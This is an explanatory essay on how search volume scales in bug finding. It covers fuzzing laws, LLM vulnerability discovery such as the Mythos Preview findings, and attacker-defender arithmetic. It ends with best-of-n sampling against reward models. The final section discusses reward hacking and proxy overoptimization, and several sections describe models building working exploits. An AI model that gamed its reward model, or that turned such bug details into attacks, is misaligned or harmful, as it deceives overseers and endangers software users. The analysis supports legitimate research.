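By August 2025, OSS-Fuzz had grown to 1,320 projects. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) puts its total at over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities. The number of projects has grown faster than the number of bugs, so the average has fallen from about 69 bugs per project in 2020 to about 38.

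### Two scaling laws

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the number of discoveries depends on the number of machines. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. They also ran AFL on six programs for four days or longer. The experiments took over four years of processor time, more than half of it in ten three-month runs on one program, libxml2.

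They found two regularities, which they call empirical laws:

- With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time.
- To find one more bug in the same time, a fuzzer needs a constant multiple of the machines.

On the 25 vulnerable programs, doubling the number of machines exposed roughly one more vulnerability each time. A straight line fitted to vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 98.6% of the variation for one-minute runs and 97.3% for eight-minute runs. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, the same kind of line explained 98.8% of the variation in how many programs crashed and over 99% in coverage.

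Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the times in their records, so a bug that one machine found after eight hours counted as a bug that eight machines would find after one. The first law is therefore an assumption of the method, which the experiment couldn't have contradicted. The second law is a real finding, but it is about time rather than machines. Each further bug took a constant multiple of the time already spent. The fits are also less impressive than they look, because all the points on a line come from the same runs, and running totals tend to rise smoothly.

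The rescaling also assumes that the machines share every useful input immediately and without overhead. In a preliminary test, 32 greybox fuzzers that didn't share their inputs scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers. Real groups of machines will do worse than the laws predict unless they share inputs efficiently.

In three of the six programs fuzzed with AFL, the number of useful inputs grew even more slowly than the logarithm of the number of machines. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

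Böhme and Falk illustrate the laws with a contest. Suppose Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It switches to 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines, twice Google's number. Böhme and Falk estimate that the attacker has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug. On 250 million machines, a hundred times Google's number, the attacker would find at most five.

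The 15% seems too low. If a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, each bug requires 100^(1/5), or about 2.5, times as many machines. A doubling should then find 0.75 bugs on average, with a roughly even chance of finding at least one. A doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so Böhme and Falk may have left out the factor of five. The broader point still holds, since even the attacker with 250 million machines finds only five bugs.

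### Why each new bug costs more

The second law follows from the arithmetic of repeated tries if some bugs are much rarer than others. If bug i has hit rate qᵢ, the expected number of different bugs found with n inputs is the sum of the chances of finding each one:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^n].

Suppose the easiest bug has a hit rate of one in 1,000, the next one in 10,000, and so on, with each bug ten times rarer than the last. The chances of finding the first four are:

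| Inputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | Expected total, including rarer bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 2.74 |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 3.74 |

Each tenfold increase in inputs finds one more bug. For small q, (1 − q)^n is almost exactly e^(−qn), which depends only on the product of q and n. Multiplying n by ten therefore gives every bug the chance of being found that the next easier bug had before. The easiest bug was already nearly certain to be found, so the total rises by one.

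More generally, if each bug is r times rarer than the last, each new bug takes r times as many inputs to find, and the number found after n inputs grows like log n / log r. When r is 10, a hundred times as many inputs adds two bugs. These returns are much poorer than on the Kaggle leaderboard, where a hundred times as many random submissions inflated the score ten times as much.

If each input has probability q of triggering a particular bug, doubling the number of inputs n nearly doubles the chance of finding that bug, as long as n is well below 1/q. Extra machines are therefore very useful to an attacker who wants one particular bug. The number of inputs needed rises steeply only for someone who keeps looking for new bugs after finding the easier ones.

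The law also fails if all bugs are equally easy to find, because a modest increase in inputs would then find most of them at about the same time. Böhme and Falk simulated up to 1,000 bugs whose rarity varied evenly on a logarithmic scale and got lines that looked like their measurements, but they did not measure the hit rates directly. The calculation also assumes fixed hit rates, while a greybox fuzzer's hit rates rise as it collects better samples. Böhme and Falk therefore offer the calculation as an explanation, not a proof.

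### The long tail inside a single program

LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so Böhme and Falk's bug counts are the number of programs it crashed. They show that some programs are much harder to crash than others, but not how much more fuzzing each new bug in the same program takes than the last.

In *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, Zhao and Liu (2016) ran a blackbox fuzzer, which randomly flips bits in sample files, 60,000 times on several Linux programs. About one run in 15 caused a crash, and the 4,000 crashes came from 363 different bugs. A small number of bugs caused a large share of the crashes, while most bugs caused only a few each.

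Zhao and Liu modelled this long tail by assuming that the hit rate of the i-th easiest bug is proportional to i^(−α). They estimated α to be 2.21 for ffmpeg, a video tool, and 3.53 for jpegtran, an image tool. After n runs, a fuzzer has probably found most bugs with hit rates above 1/n, so the number found grows roughly as n^(1/α). Finding twice as many bugs takes 2^α times as many runs, which is 4.6 times as many for ffmpeg and about 12 times for jpegtran.

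Zhao and Liu's result is more favourable to search volume than Böhme and Falk's law, under which the percentage increase in runs needed for each new bug never shrinks. In Zhao and Liu's model, going from 10 bugs to 11 in ffmpeg takes 23% more runs, while going from 100 to 101 takes only 2% more.

It isn't clear which model is better for long searches. Zhao and Liu chose each α to reproduce the total number of bugs found, so matching that total doesn't test the model. The shape of the predicted curve also matched for five of the six programs they modelled, but they couldn't apply a standard test of fit because nobody knows how many easier bugs the fuzzer had missed. Their data also cover a very short search, since 60,000 runs take one minute at 1,000 inputs a second.

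The choice of model matters most for attackers with few machines. Böhme and Falk model the attacker's search as a continuation of Google's, but a real attacker makes independent random tries and may find a bug that Google missed by chance. If the defender has made D tries and the attacker makes A, the chance that only the attacker finds bug i is (1 − qᵢ)^D − (1 − qᵢ)^(D+A). Summed over all bugs, this is S(D + A) − S(D), so the attacker can expect to find as many new bugs as the defender would have found with A more tries.

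If finding each bug takes 2.5 times the resources of the last, an attacker with a thirtieth of the software company's resources can expect to find only about 0.04 new bugs. Zhao and Liu simulated the same contest with their long-tail model, giving the attacker 10,000 runs and the company 300,000. On average, the attacker still found two bugs in ffmpeg and one in the PDF viewer xpdf that the company had missed.

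Rare bugs were not clearly less dangerous either. Zhao and Liu used an automatic tool to rate how easily an attacker could exploit each bug, and found no strong relationship between this rating and the bug's hit rate.

### When random tests beat systematic ones

A tester can also analyse the program to choose inputs more carefully, but this makes each test slower. Böhme and Paul calculated how much slower it can be before random testing becomes more efficient.

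One analysis of software testing divides all possible inputs into k groups. The inputs in a group either all trigger the same error or trigger no error. Random testing takes one unit of time per test and often hits a group it has already tested. Idealised systematic testing takes c units of time per test and never tests the same group twice. The goal of both is to test groups that together contain a share x of all possible inputs.

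Suppose first that all the groups are the same size. The systematic tester has to test xk groups, which takes cxk units of time. After n random tests, the share of groups still untested is (1 − 1/k)^n, or about e^(−n/k). Setting this equal to 1 − x gives n = −k ln(1 − x). Random testing is therefore faster when

c > −ln(1 − x)/x.

For 90% of inputs, the threshold is 2.6. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, systematic testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than 26 milliseconds per test. For 99% of inputs, the threshold is 4.65.

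When the groups differ in size, a group containing a share p of the inputs adds at most pe^(−np) to the expected untested share. This is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en). All k groups together therefore leave at most k/(en) untested, and random testing needs at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. Comparing this with cxk shows that random testing is certain to be faster on average when

c > 1/(ex(1 − x)).

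This matches the bound that Böhme and Paul prove with a longer argument. The worst-case threshold is 4.1 for 90% of inputs (41 milliseconds against 10) and 37 for 99%. In their simulations with four distributions of group sizes, the actual threshold for 99% was never above 7.

Testing 99% of inputs may still miss most of the bugs, since rare inputs can trigger many of them. Attackers deliberately look for such inputs. Böhme and Paul therefore also compared how many errors random and systematic testing find in a fixed time. In one simulation, they divided the inputs into 1,000 groups, most of which each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and 20 groups contained errors. After 10,000 tests, random testing had found fewer than three of the 20 on average. A systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find at least as many.

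Real systematic tools sometimes test the same group twice and miss others, which lowers these thresholds. But the idealised tester also does not know which groups contain errors and chooses among the untested ones at random. A tester who can recognise suspicious code could spend far longer on each test and still do better, because more of those tests would find errors.

Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones later. Once random testing has covered j of k equal groups, it needs 1/(1 − j/k) tests on average to reach a new one. Switching saves time when this number exceeds c, the ratio of the time a systematic test takes to the time a random one takes. If a systematic test takes five times as long, that happens after random testing has covered 80% of the groups. In their simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods,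 or beat both.

### What fuzzers still find

Recent data from OSS-Fuzz also show that the easiest bugs are found first. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects, each with at least a year of records. Early sessions found bugs at a high rate because many were already in the code when the project joined. Coverage kept rising afterwards. The data included 49,470 reports of bugs that developers had since fixed, or about one for every 23 sessions.

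Both scaling laws describe a program that doesn't change, but developers keep changing their code and adding new bugs, some of them easy to find. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study that traced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes. OSS-Fuzz can therefore keep finding bugs indefinitely without contradicting the laws.

Bugs can also take a long time to find. Kato and colleagues cite an analysis of OSS-Fuzz in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its repair was 324 days. Developers typically fixed a bug within about two days of its detection, so nearly all of the delay came before the bug was found.

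Kato and colleagues tested whether predicting where new vulnerabilities are likely could make extra fuzzing more efficient. They trained a model on 15 projects to estimate, from each day's code changes and coverage, whether developers had introduced a vulnerability that day, which had happened on only 2.3% of days. They then used records of 968 vulnerabilities to simulate different ways of assigning extra fuzzing sessions. Although the model was far from perfect, the best method that used its predictions needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability, compared with 172 for a simple rule that ignored them.

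Stopping early can also save resources. Kato and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers used predictions and the slowdown in coverage to end 24-hour fuzzing campaigns 6–12 hours early, missing less than half a bug on average.

A fuzzing run that finds nothing can put an upper limit on how common a program's vulnerabilities are, although Böhme's *STADS* (2018) cites an argument that no such run, however long, can give any confidence that there are none. If n independent random inputs cause no crash, the chance that a random input causes one is probably below 3/n, because a higher chance would have produced at least one crash 95% of the time. After 10 trillion inputs without a crash, that limit is three in 10 trillion. An attacker who can run only 100 billion inputs from the same blackbox fuzzer would then have at most about a 3% chance of a crash, but one who can run 10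 trillion, as the defender did, could still have a 95% chance.

This limit applies only to inputs that the fuzzer could have generated. OSS-Fuzz tests a library through short programs called fuzz targets, which pass inputs to selected functions. If no target calls the faulty code in the right way, the bug's hit rate is zero and extra machines don't help. The Hacker News (2024) reports one such bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. The bug had probably been there for two decades, and Google said no existing human-written target could have found it.

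## Software bugs that fuzzers missed and language models found

A fuzzer can also miss a bug in code that it runs repeatedly. FFmpeg, the video tool that Zhao and Liu fuzzed, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without exposing the problem.

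Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and initially gave it only to organisations that build or maintain important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes the bugs Anthropic's researchers had found with it. Many were in programs that people and fuzzers had already searched for years, so search volume can be compared with understanding on the same targets, though not always on the same budget.

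### Why random videos missed the FFmpeg bug

H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into pieces called slices, which FFmpeg numbers. FFmpeg uses the number 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but if a frame has 65,536, one of them is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats that number as the marker and crashes.

To trigger the bug, a fuzzer that randomly changes real video files would have to add tens of thousands of valid slices to one frame. Rewarding partial progress helps little, because the fuzzer has already reached the faulty line and going from 1,000 slices to 10,000 opens no new branch that would cause it to keep the longer file. Someone reading the code only has to notice that a slice number can equal the marker, and can then build a file that triggers the bug every time.

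Carlini and colleagues did not consider this bug critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. They also made several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000 and found several other bugs.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple procedure for each program:

1. Ask the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs.
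2. Start a separate copy of the model on each file, beginning with the most promising, and ask it to find a vulnerability.
3. Let it read the code and run the program to test its suspicions. It reports either no bug or a bug with steps to reproduce it.
4. Ask another copy whether the reported bug is real and important.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding the bug, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

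Most of the other runs covered different files, so they were not just unlucky attempts at the same task. The large number of runs made up for not knowing where the bug was. Starting with the highest-rated files meant searching the most promising places first.

The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, each finding cost at most $500. If an hour on one processor costs five cents and a fuzzer tries 1,000 inputs a second, OSS-Fuzz's early rate of 1.5 trillion inputs per bug comes to about $21,000 per bug. Its later average of 3.5 machine-years per bug comes to about $1,500 if each machine had one processor. The programs and bugs were different, so this rough comparison doesn't establish which method is cheaper in general. But $20 for one run isn't necessarily expensive when an alternative needs trillions of tries.

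### One run at each entry point

Carlini and colleagues came closest to a comparison at equal effort. They tested three models on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, running each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds in its inputs. They graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

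| Worst result of a run | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 (complete control) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos found between 2.2 and 4 times as many of the milder crashes as either older model, depending on whether the tier 1 counts include the tier 2 crashes. But it costs five times as much per token (word or word fragment) as Opus 4.6. If both models used the same number of tokens per run, Opus 4.6 found more of these crashes per dollar.

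The experiment doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 or Mythos would find more crashes on an equal budget. Five runs of Opus 4.6 might not beat one run of Mythos, because the first run at each entry point probably found the easiest bugs, so the next four would find fewer.

Opus 4.6's lower price does not make up for its lower success rate at producing working attacks. It turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. At a fifth of the price, Opus 4.6 could make five times as many attempts for the same money, but it would succeed only about ten times if its success rate held.

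*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps on two outside benchmarks. In ExploitGym, models receive a known bug and have two hours to build an attack that uses it. Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 bugs and Opus 4.6 on 15. ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Mythos built complete attacks for 21 of them. Only one other model built any, and it completed two while running in its developer's own software.

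The difference between finding and attacking is even clearer in later models. In a system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results from a newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test, with about 830 entry points. Mythos 5.1 produced at least a basic crash in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 reached the top tier 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. The entry points all had known crashing inputs, which helps explain why the success rates were much higher than in April and may also hide differences in how well the models find rarer bugs.

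### AISLE's case for many adequate searchers

The security company AISLE argues that finding bugs doesn't require a model like Mythos. AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. But *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, lists more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities that the company has found in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 that the encryption library OpenSSL fixed in one security release. AISLE used models from several companies, and Fort writes that Anthropic's did not consistently do better than the rest.

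Fort extracted the relevant code for two of the bugs that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. One was a 17-year-old FreeBSD bug that could let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. All eight models identified it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The other, a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, was harder. One model explained it fully, another explained most of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

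Fort concludes that many adequate, inexpensive models searching all of a company's code will find more bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. No small model was best at everything, which is another reason to use several.

A follow-up experiment strengthens the economic argument. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that applies an inexpensive model to every file in a program. For each file, the model writes a short security briefing, looks for bugs and then reviews its findings several times. It can search the rest of the code for specific words, but it can't run the program. Fort used the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and all the test runs cost under $100 in total.

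That is less than 0.3 cents per FreeBSD file, while the Mythos runs on OpenBSD cost up to $20 each on average, or roughly 7,000 times as much. Even if Mythos found the bug on every run, a small model with a better than one in 7,000 chance of spotting it in a given file would find it at a lower model cost. GPT-5.4-nano found the FreeBSD bug in two of three tries when given the whole file.

### When the models had to find the code

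The most common objection to Fort's first test was that the models had been given the relevant code, whereas a searcher with millions of lines to read has to find those few lines first. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, adds that the prompt for the OpenBSD bug pointed to the faulty calculation. Fort had acknowledged that the tests did not show small models finding bugs on their own, but many people who cited the tests left that out.

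Two other security companies gave models whole files and got conflicting results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each with a simple request to find the vulnerability, and reports that none correctly identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD bug. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD bug, and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one. Both models only partly explained the FFmpeg bug. Scanning a file cost under $30.

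Differences in prompts and surrounding software probably explain much of the conflict, but eight tries are also very few. A model with a 31% chance of finding a bug would miss it all eight times about 5% of the time. Semgrep argues that a model that needs ten runs to find a bug is still a reasonable choice if it costs a tenth as much.

A single run can be misleading. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, one of which contained the publicised bug. Neither model's final list included the bug. One model had hallucinated a safety check that wasn't in the code, but it found the bug in all 17 further scans of the same file. The other had found the bug but then lowered its confidence in the finding during review. The finding survived in 11 of 14 repeats of that review.

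These repeats were cheap because clearbluejar already knew which file to scan again. Someone without that knowledge would have to repeat the scan on every file, which would multiply the cost and the number of false alarms.

### False alarms and the cost of checking

Two days after publishing the first test, Fort reported a more serious problem in an update. A reader had given one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12.

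A warning from these models was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the bug was present as when it had been repaired. If one function in 1,000 had such a bug, a warning would raise the probability to about 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary functions would probably produce fewer false alarms than repaired ones, which still look suspicious. But the test shows that recognising a bug in code selected because it has one is weak evidence that a model can find bugs.

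The full scanner adds a briefing and repeated reviews. Using it, a partly different set of six models reported the bug in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty file and in one of 18 on the repaired file, so a report was 13 times as likely when the bug was present. The extra steps made the models better at telling the two files apart, although the models also missed the bug more often.

Scanning a whole program can produce many false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. The FreeBSD scan left hundreds of findings. Fort used AI coding assistants to help review the 30–40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were real and previously unknown. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. Both the inexpensive scan and the stronger checking therefore contributed to this result.

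clearbluejar read all 30 findings from one model's scan and found one real defect, which was not the bug the test was about. Suppose an expert's check costs $100 per finding. At that rate, each real bug costs $3,000 in checking, compared with a few dollars for the scan itself. If 94% of findings were real, each real bug would cost only $106 to check. A more expensive model can therefore be the better buy if it raises fewer false alarms.

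Better software around the model can also reduce the number of findings to review. clearbluejar added a step in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate test, the step kept the publicised bug all five times. The whole project cost about $12.

The most reliable way to check whether a suspected bug is real is to run the program and see whether it crashes. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found. They used a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs, and report that all 112 were real. A fuzzer needs no extra step for this check because every try is already an input, but a language model has to write an input that triggers the bug, which takes some of the same skill as building an attack.

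### How higher spending confuses the comparison

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding bugs than about exploiting them. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

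Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for bug-finding that was still hard enough, so it counted published vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The timing suggests that Mythos caused the increase, but spending on the search for bugs rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners and other participants, and OpenAI had started its own programme.

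A sharp rise in findings can come from a better model, more searching, or both. In May, the organisations reported 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities as in 2025. If they had examined four times as much code, an older model might have produced the same rise. Nobody had used AI to look for bugs in much of this code before, so Mythos may have found many easy ones because it was the first model used on it.

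Evidence from individual projects is mixed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. The first Mythos scan of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. There was probably less to find in curl, because other AI tools had already scanned it and it does far less than a browser.

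The advantage also depends on the kind of bug. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find website flaws that let one user open another user's records. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run. Semgrep notes that it graded Mythos differently and that Mythos was also looking for many other kinds of flaw.

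Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was clearly better at building attacks, but that its advantage in finding bugs on a fixed budget is uncertain. That advantage may come mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs matter. Cloudflare, a partner in the project, similarly reports that earlier models would find an interesting bug and explain it well but stop before showing whether an attacker could exploit it, while Mythos could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack.

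### From sparse to dense search

Lower search costs also change the contest between attackers and defenders. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious bugs, and each side independently finds 2% of them. The attacker has 20 bugs, and the defender has found, on average, only 0.4 of them. The defender's work barely reduces the attacker's supply because each side finds so few of the bugs that they rarely find the same one.

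Software security has mostly relied on human experts, who are scarce, and on fuzzing, which needs someone to write a target for each part of the code. A language model needs only the code and a short request, so a defender can use one to search all of the code. If the defender finds and fixes 90 of 100 bugs and the attacker finds two of the rest, the attacker has only those two to exploit.

Attackers can use the same tools, however. If the attacker finds a share *a* of N bugs, and the defender independently finds and fixes a share *d*, the attacker is left with

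N × a × (1 − d).

When attackers and defenders each find 2% of the 1,000 bugs, attackers find about 20 that defenders missed. That number rises to 250 when each side finds half, and it is still 90 when each finds 90%. More searching by both sides can therefore help attackers for some time before it helps defenders, unless defenders get a head start, which is one argument for giving them a new model first.

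In practice the two sides don't search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same bugs, leaving the attacker fewer bugs than the formula predicts. Small differences in luck matter less when both sides repeat the search many times.

It isn't clear how close anyone is to finding nearly all the bugs. Each new generation of models might find subtler bugs that the last one missed. The similar crash rates of Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 suggest that newer models may improve bug discovery less than they improve attacks, but only for entry points where crashes were already known.

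### More findings than people can check

The formula counts bugs the defender has fixed, and fixing has been much slower than finding. A patch can help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the bug and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Mythos has also turned known vulnerabilities of this kind into working attacks.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded Anthropic's figures for open-source software in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November. The figures cover all of Anthropic's Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

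| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Carlini and colleagues had reported only 198 manual reviews in early April, so the firms were reviewing about 900 a month. At that rate, the rest would take almost three years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic described human validation as its bottleneck.

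*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, gives a harsher assessment. It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on the dashboard. VulnCheck had separately identified 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, and knew of attackers using only two of them. The small number of known attacks is weak evidence of how dangerous the bugs would have been if attackers had found them first.

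The ledger also roughly indicates how often different searchers find the same bug. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 (23%) were duplicates. VulnCheck gives a figure of 4.4% because it divides the duplicates by all 37,966 candidates, most of which were not yet in the ledger. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix bugs that waited too long, but some duplicates may be bugs that Claude found twice, so 23% probably overstates the overlap with other searchers.

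In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check the results themselves. It had also sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings. The curl project received 45 reports and had published 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

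Six of the 25 assessed reports (24%) were real vulnerabilities, far below the 94.2% that the outside firms had confirmed. The firms reviewed mainly findings that looked serious, and they counted a bug as real even if the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Curl's maintainers had also already fixed most of the bugs that earlier scanners could find. When fewer real bugs remain, a larger share of a scanner's reports will be wrong, even if it raises false alarms at the same rate.

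## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model

A crash detector is hard to fool, but no comparable test can check whether an answer is helpful or a summary is fair. Developers therefore train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to imitate human judgement. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its score for an answer people haven't seen is a proxy for what they would think of it.

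The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Resampling code until it passes its tests is a similar search with a different evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that best-of-n needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but that picking the top scorer can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring answer tends to be one the reward model overrated, just as the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's worth.

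### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring this effect takes many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion weights in place of people. Its score, which they called the gold score, served as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then selected answers using a smaller model's score and checked how the gold score changed.

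One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A language model with 1.2 billion weights wrote the answers, and a proxy reward model with 12 million weights chose among them.

| Answers drawn | Subject of the winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
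| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, and further sampling replaced it with wrong ones. Results for single questions are erratic, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many questions. The last row also shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person, because it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture errors of this kind.

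### How far n samples can move a model

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to compare different amounts of selection. Selection makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the answers that selection produces.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. Any of the n draws could produce that answer, and it wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The logarithm of this is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winning answers, log u averages −1/n, so

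KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact when no two answers tie. Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of its square root, d.

| Samples | KL divergence | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| 50 billion | 23.6 | 4.86 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 increases d by only 30%. Doubling d from its value at 1,000 samples would take about 50 billion samples. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the original model for any practical number of samples.

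### Where the gold score peaks

The average gold score R, measured from the score of an unselected answer, followed a simple law:

R = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α is the initial rate at which selection improves the answers, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

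The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. It falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, and beyond that point an answer picked at random would be better on average than the selected one.

Because d grows so slowly, the harm from drawing too many samples depends heavily on where the peak falls. If the peak is at 1,000 samples, drawing 60,000 loses only about 9% of the maximum gain, and losing all of it would take 50 billion. If the peak is at ten samples, the whole gain is lost by about 740 samples. Even a modest search can therefore be harmful when the reward model is weak, though a good model allows a very large one.

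Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more selection. More training data helped too, but proxies of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also compared answers generated by language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In best-of-n sampling, that means almost the same number of samples. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how much selection exploits the proxy, was also nearly the same for both models.

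This makes sense if the language model only supplies candidates. A larger model writes better answers, but best-of-n does not direct it towards the reward model's mistakes. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was trying to manipulate its evaluator. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down for models that can do this.

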